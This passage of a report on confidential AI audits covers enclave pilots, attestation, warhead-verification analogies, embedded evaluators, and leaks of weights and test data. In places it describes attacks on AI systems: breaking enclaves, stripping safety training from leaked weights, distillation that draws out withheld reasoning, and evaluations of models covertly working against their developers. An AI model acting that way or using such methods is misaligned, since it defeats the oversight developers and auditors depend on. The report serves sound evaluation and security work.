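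At the listed prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave that includes a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. Even at the prototype's speed, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about 30 hours and cost less than $12, which an auditor could accept.

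The model and benchmarks were public, so the prototype tested the technology but couldn't show whether two organisations would trust it with real secrets.

### Five rows and a 28-minute call

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial that looked at the organisational side, with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, software for computing on other people's private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as the first practical test across two organisations of using NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with enclave features, to evaluate AI.

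The trial used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's test. A researcher first developed the evaluation code using mock versions, which had the same format as the real assets but invented contents. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, checked the enclave on Microsoft's cloud and approved the run. Only the researcher who started the run received the result.

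The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what the machine should do. They complained about the amount of technical detail and asked for something like the padlock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection.

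The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a commercial model. The trial also raised a problem for larger systems that run on a cluster of GPUs, where the timing of messages between machines could reveal proprietary details even if the messages are encrypted.

### Gemini and the reserved prompts

The next pilot involved information that its owners wanted to keep secret. In August 2026, Google, OpenMined and three partners published an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They call it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class. The partners were MLCommons (a consortium that produces benchmarks), the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing body led by Miles Brundage. Flash-Lite had been generally available since July 2025, and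 Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

The machine was a Google Cloud server with a single H100 GPU and an Intel processor whose enclave technology, TDX, encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Google streamed the weights into the server. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons keeps for its AILuminate safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers had written them under non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that set the grading criteria, where AVERI had representatives.

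PySyft let each side submit code and assets, and ran nothing until both had approved. The party that launches such an enclave gains one extra power, the ability to switch it off, but that is of little use to a developer that can't see how the test is going.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, which was mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures, and took no payment.

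In this arrangement, AVERI received every answer in full, whereas the Cambridge design releases only a total. Human graders need the text and can catch things an automatic grader misses. But the answers are then stored on the auditor's computers, where the enclave no longer protects them. Google also couldn't read what was leaving its machine, so it had to rely on its review of AVERI's code to be sure that no weights went out with the answers. A cap on output size would help, because 1,000 answers of 200 tokens come to less than a megabyte, while the weights of even a small language model take up gigabytes.

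The Singapore institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues say very little else about it.

They report no safety score for either run, so the public learned that the procedure works but not how often Flash-Lite gave harmful answers. They also did not publish a comparison between the reserved prompts and older AILuminate prompts run in the same enclave. A better score on the older prompts would have been evidence of contamination.

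### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of their design in several ways. Rewriting Flash-Lite to use only functions from open-source libraries would have been too much work, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". They told AVERI, which accepted the set-up. The allowlist was meant to rule out inference code that could send the prompts to Google. AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave's software and on Google's good faith for the code it couldn't inspect.

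The enclave's operating system came from Google too. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody outside Google can rebuild it and get the same hash.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the design, each party checks the report itself, without having to rely on a central service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that using Google's services meant AVERI had to trust Google more.

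The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to conspire against the customer. In the Gemini pilot, the cloud company was also the developer whose model was being tested. The 2024 trial separated these roles more cleanly, since it ran on Microsoft's cloud, relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to verify the attestation, and tested neither company's model. A cloud company with no stake in the result seems a better host for a secret prompt set, but the developer would then have to send its weights outside its own data centres.

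AVERI also needed to know which model it was testing. The pilot's attestation covers the software, but Google loaded the weights afterwards. Trask and colleagues describe no step that ties those weights to the model Google's customers use. In the Cambridge design, the enclave also signs a hash of the weights, and an enclave that serves customers won't start if its model has a different hash. More simply, the auditor could send the same ordinary prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would reveal a very different model but might miss one trained to be slightly more cautious.

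Scale is the other limit. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold them. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many encrypted machines as their next milestone. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes newer chips that can run in confidential mode in groups of up to eight. Such a group would allow considerably larger models than Flash-Lite but falls short of a large cluster.

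### How much slower an enclave is

Trask and colleagues give the pilot's overhead as "less than 5%", citing a 2023 NVIDIA post about the H100 rather than a measurement of the pilot. The 2024 trial used the same figure.

Schambach and colleagues measured the overhead on the H200, a later GPU, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Confidential mode cut tokens per second by 35.0% to 62.8%. The loss was greatest when the machine handled one request at a time and shrank as it handled more at once, up to 64. They attribute the slowdown to encrypted traffic between the CPU and GPU, which matters less when the GPU has more work to do between transfers. NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell chips reach up to 98% of normal speed with software tuned for confidential mode.

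These figures can all be right, because they come from different chips, software and workloads. The 5% figure is probably a best case. The slowdown hardly matters for a one-off audit. Even at the worst rate Schambach and colleagues found, a one-hour test would take less than three hours, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than computation does.

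### Other trials since the spring of 2026

MLCommons has used the same combination of H100, Intel TDX and Google Cloud for medicine. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for testing medical AI, can now run a developer's private model on a hospital's private scans inside an enclave. Researchers are using it for brain tumours, which are rare enough that no single hospital has many cases. In their wider validation work, one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another, which shows why hidden test data is useful.

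In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). They plan to study how to evaluate AI when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, and NIST intends to use the findings in voluntary standards. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

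NIST also runs a programme that relies on a trusted host. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a closed test environment, launched in July 2026, where some participants submit datasets and others submit models. NIST promises that nobody will train on the data. This is much simpler than an enclave if everyone trusts NIST, but it doesn't help a developer that is unwilling to give the government its weights.

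No further double-blind evaluation of a proprietary language model seems to have appeared by late November 2026, but the hardware is spreading for other reasons. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing enclaves to keep customers' prompts private, and that several smaller companies already sell such a service. If developers adapt their largest models to run in enclaves for customers, an auditor could use the same set-up without needing one built specially.

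### An attacker in the data centre

Three hardware studies from late 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that attackers with physical access to a machine could defeat the protections of widely used enclaves from Intel and AMD. Memory encryption is supposed to protect data even from such attackers. TEE.fail covered Intel TDX, the technology used in the Gemini pilot. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist this kind of attack.

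That reply is narrower than the claims in some papers on audits. Schnabl and colleagues say their design withstands attackers with physical access, and Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the memory. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. An auditor should ask who has physical access to the hardware before relying on any of these statements.

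In the Gemini pilot, the host was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. The enclave still gives good protection against accidental contamination, because prompts sent through an ordinary API can leak by accident, while physically extracting them from an enclave takes a deliberate act by skilled people. It gives weaker protection against a host that is determined to cheat, though the company would find the extraction hard to explain if anyone found out.

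Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that outsiders can later rely on the result from whichever vendor they trust. This makes the audit more credible but puts the weights and the prompts at greater risk, because breaking any one machine exposes them.

Software has caused more trouble than hardware. Miller describes two break-ins in November 2026 at companies that sell enclave-protected AI. One company's server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked as intended, but an intruder exploited a flaw in the software inside the enclave. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, covered the relevant code but missed a flaw in a third company's encryption. Reviewers of an audit enclave could also miss flaws, so approval by both sides is weaker protection than it sounds.

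### Who could reuse an attestation

The pilots focused on secrecy, with little consideration of who else might find the evidence convincing. An attestation is an ordinary digital signature, so anyone with a copy can check it against the manufacturer's certificates. Its value to an outsider depends on what the enclave put into the signed report.

| What the hardware signs | Where | What it shows an outsider |
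|---|---|---|
| The software and the enclave's new public key | Gemini pilot | A genuine chip loaded this software |
| Hashes of the model and the test, tied to the score | Attestable Audits | This model got this score on this test |
| A hash of the model with a prompt and its answer | Attestable Audits, when customers use the model | This model gave this answer to this prompt |

Schnabl and colleagues want their attestations to convince outsiders, so their enclave publishes them in a public log. They imagine the operator of a self-driving car using an attestation in court after an accident to show that the car ran an audited model. A customer could likewise show a regulator a bad answer that the audit should have prevented. Miller describes the same practice among companies that sell private AI services, whose public logs let an outsider check, long afterwards, what ran on a given day.

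In the running example, a signed result of "12 of 1,000" would be as useful to a rival as to the developer. If the enclave also signed each answer, a plaintiff's lawyer who obtained the file would no longer have to trust the auditor about anything in it.

A signature can also remain valid after the result it certifies is no longer good evidence. If the auditor later discovers that 600 of the prompts had leaked before the test, the signature on "12 of 1,000" will still be valid. The auditor can publish a correction in the log, but a buyer who sees only the certificate won't know about it.

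TEE.fail describes hardware attacks that in some cases obtained the keys used to sign attestations. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a false attestation, so a developer could plausibly dismiss a genuine certificate as forged. This gives the developer some deniability, but it also means the auditor can't be sure that a certificate is genuine.

### An attestation for one reader

The enclave can convince the auditor without signing the result. Suppose the hardware signs only the software and the enclave's public key, as in the six steps above. The auditor checks the signature and uses the public key to agree on a session key with the enclave. The enclave then sends the answers with a tag computed from that session key, as in the chat protocol OTR. The tag convinces no one but the auditor, because the auditor could have computed it too. The signed report proves only that a genuine chip loaded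 this software, and doesn't show how many answers were harmful.

The Gemini pilot may already have worked like this. Its hardware signed the software and a key for the encrypted channel, and Trask and colleagues don't mention any signature on the answers. They also don't discuss deniability, so if AVERI's records are deniable, that may not have been intended.

In a pilot deliberately designed to avoid reusable evidence, the agreed software must never sign an answer, which the developer can check by reading the code before it sends the weights. The software should also be generic, with the audit's own code arriving later in encrypted form, because a signed report that identifies the audit would prove that it took place. The auditor must also be able to forge the authentication tags, which is harder to ensure. If the auditor keeps the session key locked in its own enclave, it can't forge the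 tags, and it can use that fact to convince others that the answers are genuine, as in the attack on Signal.

If the parties want the hardware to authenticate the result itself, they could use the either-or proof from designated-verifier schemes. The enclave would obtain a signature on the result, keep the signature inside, and send the auditor a proof that either a genuine chip signed this result or the sender knows the auditor's secret key. Checking one signature takes far less computation than running a language model, so this proof should need little computation compared with those in the previous section.

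Schambach and colleagues explain that on Intel's hardware, the component that signs reports sits on the host machine, outside the protected virtual machine. The host could therefore copy the signed report on its way back and have transferable evidence. To prevent this, the enclave could have the hardware sign only a randomised commitment to the result, which would reveal nothing about the result to the host.

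None of the pilots tried either approach. The first looks easier because it uses only standard encryption. The parties could also make the total convincing to everyone while keeping the 12 harmful texts deniable, as they could with cryptographic proofs.

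## Physical experiments and on-site inspection

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of checking an object without learning its secrets long before AI auditors did. Past arms-control treaties relied on counting missiles and bombers, which are hard to hide. Under a treaty on stored warheads, inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead and not a dummy. The country that owns the warhead (the host) won't let them look inside, because the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material are among its most closely guarded secrets.

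### A reading that is always flat

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a test in which nobody measures the secret. A source fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the number that, added to the expected count, gives an agreed total.

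Suppose the agreed value is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 600 counts at one detector. The host preloads that detector with 400, so the inspector reads 1,000. The warhead adds 250 counts at a second detector, behind a thicker part, so the host preloads 750 and the inspector again reads 1,000. If an altered item adds 550 at the first detector, the inspector reads 950.

The agreed value is what the detector would record with nothing in the beam, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from a row of 1,000s. Outsiders can't treat the row as proof either, since anyone with a neutron source could produce it. The inspector is convinced because they watched the test happen, like the auditor in a live zero-knowledge proof.

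Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root. A genuine item would give a count of 950 or lower about 6% of the time, so a single count of 950 is weak evidence of cheating. If the item really averaged 950, ten repetitions would total about 9,500 instead of 10,000, and the difference would be obvious because the total typically varies by only about 100.

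Random variation in the readings could also reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 400 counts into the detector each time, only the warhead's 600 would vary. The readings would then have a standard deviation of about 24 instead of 32, and an inspector with enough readings could calculate the 600. So the host uses neutrons for the preload too, which makes the 400 vary as well. The total then has a standard deviation of about 32 regardless of how the counts are split between preload and warhead.

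A cheating host could bring a fake that adds 550 and a detector preloaded with 450. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead. The inspector has reason to trust the reference, perhaps because it came straight off a deployed missile. If the host has prepared different preloads for the reference and the fake, the inspector has an even chance of swapping them and reading 1,050 and 950. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

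An earlier design hid the counts differently. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold equally many marbles without revealing how many. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs, and Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. This design relied on a hypothetical detector that discards part of its count, whereas the complement method needs only a detector that adds up its exposures.

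### Aluminium and steel cubes

The 2014 results were computer calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory test of the method. The test "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. The seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble that stays in place, so the detector keeps its count without electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could bug.

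They measured five objects ten times each, with an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles per detector over the ten runs.

| Object under the hood | Chance that an identical object would deviate this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in $10^{16}$ |
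| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily caught the first three fakes. The last would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only readings that a genuine item had less than a 1% chance of producing. A 5% limit would have caught it but would also have rejected one genuine item in 20. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small.

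The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, and the same team acted as both host and inspector. Princeton University (2016) listed open questions, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, how to look after the preloaded detectors, and whether anyone can safely fire neutrons at a real weapon. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a later experiment that used slower neutrons to compare objects and distinguish between their isotopes. Because a secret filter sits in the beam, inspectors can learn only the combined contents of the object and the filter.

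### What a failed test gives away

The protocol protects the host only while everything matches. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues report a Sandia National Laboratories review panel's concerns in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detector in the example shows its preload of 400, and the inspector can subtract that from 1,000 to get 600. If the object is slightly out of position, every internal boundary shows up as an edge. Misalignments too small to see in one inspection can add up over many. Philippe and colleagues' preloads had an error of just under 2%, which might matter if an inspector kept years of readings.

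The panel also expected that inspectors would want to see the equipment reject a fake, to be sure it works. But any rejection reveals part of the preload. One remedy is to pool the detectors and count them in no particular order, so that the inspector sees that something is wrong but not where. The panel wasn't sure even this would be safe.

Marleau and colleagues add that the method shows only that the objects match, so they could all be empty containers. The result is therefore only as reliable as the reference warhead, which someone has to guard between inspections. They also observe that governments want transferable evidence, because both sides would like to convince third parties that the test succeeded and that they didn't fake it together. A row of 1,000s doesn't give third parties that assurance.

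### Red light, green light

Most systems for inspecting nuclear warheads measure secret information. A radiation detector records the warhead's signature, and a closed box of electronics compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light. Engineers call this an information barrier.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the box can either check attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the signature with a template recorded from a trusted warhead. Glaser and colleagues point out that a host that knows the attribute thresholds also knows which fakes will pass. Comparing against a template is harder to fool, but the template contains the warhead's secrets, so someone has to store it safely.

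The long-running dispute is over whether both sides can trust the box. The host needs to know that it has no hidden way of leaking data, and the inspector needs to know that it has no hidden switch for the green light. Whichever side builds it, the other has reason to be suspicious. Designing it jointly doesn't remove the problem, because the box will probably stay with the host between inspections, where the host could tamper with it. The inspector may want to take it apart afterwards, but the host has good reason to refuse because the box will have processed secret data.

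Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that about thirty years of work on warhead inspection had produced no system that both sides would accept. Their own prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, all of which enthusiasts have mapped. The processor's designers in the 1970s are also very unlikely to have hidden a flaw in it to cheat at warhead inspections. The prototype sorts 262,144 gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares them with a template, which takes two to three minutes. It worked with small radioactive sources in the laboratory. Two newly built circuit cards connect the detector to the computer, so a suspicious inspector would have to check those too.

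Other researchers have tried to let the inspector supply the equipment. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020), the inspector makes the bubble detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, a pattern meant to be impossible to copy. The host can X-ray all the detectors for forbidden contents and destroy a random few to examine them. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* (2024) describes an analog barrier for a test for high explosives.

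An enclave for AI audits that releases only a score is also an information barrier. But the Apple IIe approach of using a simple, old computer can't make it trustworthy, because modern processors have billions of transistors and no old home computer can run a large language model.

### A sealed room in the data centre

Engineers who want rival states to be able to check each other's AI work have sketched a system that doesn't need a computer both sides trust. The complete system exists only as a design, although network monitors, one of its main parts, are ordinary commercial equipment. It would work like this:

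1. Devices on the network cables hash the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. The verifier gets only the hashes, and the developer keeps the full records.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The developer must bring the matching records into a sealed room on its own premises.
3. Inside, each side's own computers check the records against the hashes and recompute the results.
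4. The room sends out a short answer in an agreed format, on a line that both sides can watch.
5. The parties wipe the memory of everything in the room.

As in the warhead test, the random choice comes after the host has prepared its evidence. If 3,000 checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. The fast processors in the room don't have to be trustworthy, because a rigged processor can't fake a match without access to the recorded result. A small, simple device gives the processors the recorded inputs but not the result, and makes the comparison itself.

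Recomputing a result exactly is hard because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add can depend on how many requests they handle at once. The developer would have to record such details, or harmless rounding differences could look like cheating.

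The parties can prove that they have wiped a machine by filling its whole memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine with 80 GB of memory that can return any part of 80 GB of random data has no room left for a copy of the weights. This works only if the machine has no other memory. Destroying the equipment would be safer if either side suspects a hidden chip.

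For the audit with 1,000 prompts, the developer would bring in its weights and the auditor its prompts, and only the count of 12 would come out. The auditor's computer would temporarily hold the weights, so the developer would rely on the walls, the monitored line and the wiping to protect them. Failures could also leak information here, because a computer rigged to break down whenever some secret fact is true reveals one bit each time. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

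### Weights are not warheads

Someone who copies a model's weights has an exact copy of the model, while a spy who learns a warhead's design still needs plutonium and a factory to build one. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead also know that there is one fewer, but they can't tell how many copies of a model remain after watching a developer delete one.

Checking whether two objects match, as the warhead protocol was built to do, is close to trivial for model weights because they can be copied perfectly. Once the parties can access both files, a hash shows at once whether the files are identical, whereas the neutron test needs many repetitions to show that two objects are roughly the same.

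A matching hash doesn't help test whether a model is safe, because there is no certified safe model to serve as a template. Two identical models can be equally dangerous, just as matching containers can all be empty. A 2% ceiling on harmful answers is more like an attribute and has the weakness that Glaser and colleagues described.

### People inside the building

An auditor on the developer's premises can inspect things that no sealed box measures. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators work inside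 the company with access comparable to an employee's, follow models through training and talk directly to staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for on-site inspection from an evaluator's perspective. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on whether the company monitors its own use of the model. In the running example, an evaluator who could search the training data might find the 600 leaked prompts, which neither a proof of the score nor an enclave would reveal.

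On-site work probably keeps a model's weights safer than handing them over would, but it does little to keep an auditor's tests secret. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the evaluators at Anthropic use company hardware. An auditor who typed secret prompts into such a machine would have to trust the developer not to read them.

On-site inspection also relies on people, who remember what they see. Marleau and colleagues note that in warhead inspections, letting an inspector see a result counts as handing it over. AI companies can't apply that rule to evaluators they have invited in to look around. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reported that the companies worried that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators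 at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. Unnamed sources said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Arms-control exercises had already shown that such arrangements easily cause friction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, monitors in a British–American rehearsal of warhead dismantlement in 2010 and 2011 hadn't expected to have to justify certain equipment checks.

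Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. NDTV reports that six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and that METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

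Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it. These rules limit what information evaluators can take with them, but nobody has published a test of how well they work.

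Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators with an intermediate level of access can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. Goodfire will study the model's internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access granted for particular assessments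 falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

Apollo's terms also govern which evidence it can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could deny an office conversation much as it could deny an unsigned transcript, and this rule lets it decide whether to confirm what was said. If it refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

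## Case reports of leaked weights and test data

The rules for embedded evaluators treat people allowed in the building as a possible source of leaks. Most known leaks of AI models do seem to have started with someone who had legitimate access, though none of those people was a safety auditor.

### Leaked weights and borrowed access

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. Enthusiasts were soon running the smaller models on laptops, and Meta couldn't recover the copies through takedown requests. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models and blamed an employee of a customer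 with early access. Mistral had put a watermark in the copy, which may help trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

That customer had permission to hold the file, as an auditor with a copy of the weights would. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that when a company publishes a model's weights on purpose, people can run the model on their own hardware, where the company can't see how they use it, and remove its safety training. Anyone with leaked weights can do the same. An audit of the original is then little evidence of the copy's safety, because a model that gave harmful answers to 1.2% of dangerous requests may answer nearly all of them once someone removes its tendency to refuse.

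Outsiders can also gain access to a model without getting its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted set of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group on a private Discord channel got in on launch day by guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, adds that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

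Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that this affected its core systems. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Neither report says that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

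Hackers who broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026 reached some weights. Fireworks runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, so it holds files that belong to other companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, when a criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", the passwords and keys that programs use to connect to each other. The second started on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A day later, the intruders used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own job and obtained more customer data.

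On 9 November, Fireworks published a fuller account that listed model weights among the leaked data, but reports differ on their condition. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls them incomplete, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them unfinished and says they came from a small number of customers. The difference matters because a fragment of a weights file may be useless on its own, but a model saved partway through training can often run. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which also relays Bloomberg, reports that the intruders gained access to tens of thousands of files.

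The weights may not have been the target. Fireworks linked the break-ins to "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal access to a company's AI accounts and resell it. Greig reports that such thefts have cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day. Fireworks also found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its main service for running models, which by default stores neither. This somewhat supports using zero data retention to protect an auditor's prompts, since it leaves no stored prompts to steal.

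None of these four leaks came through a safety auditor, but that is weak evidence that auditors are careful, because few of them have had weights that could leak. Trask and colleagues say that evaluators do receive weights for some high-stakes tests, but that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as evaluators working as its employees. The leak most closely connected to testing was the first Fireworks break-in, which, according to 杨, exposed keys that a few customers had stored for their own evaluation jobs.

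### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

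That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, fewer than the 1,000 in the running example, so a single account may not stand out. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt that all targeted the same skill. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

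These are accusations by a competitor, based on account records that outsiders can't inspect. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later made similar claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' data. China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

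OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in July 2026, to extract the reasoning that its models write while working through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to draw this reasoning out, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut copiers' data collection by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate and can cover only the copying it detects. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have also bought logs of other people's conversations held through legitimate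 accounts, which is much harder to stop.

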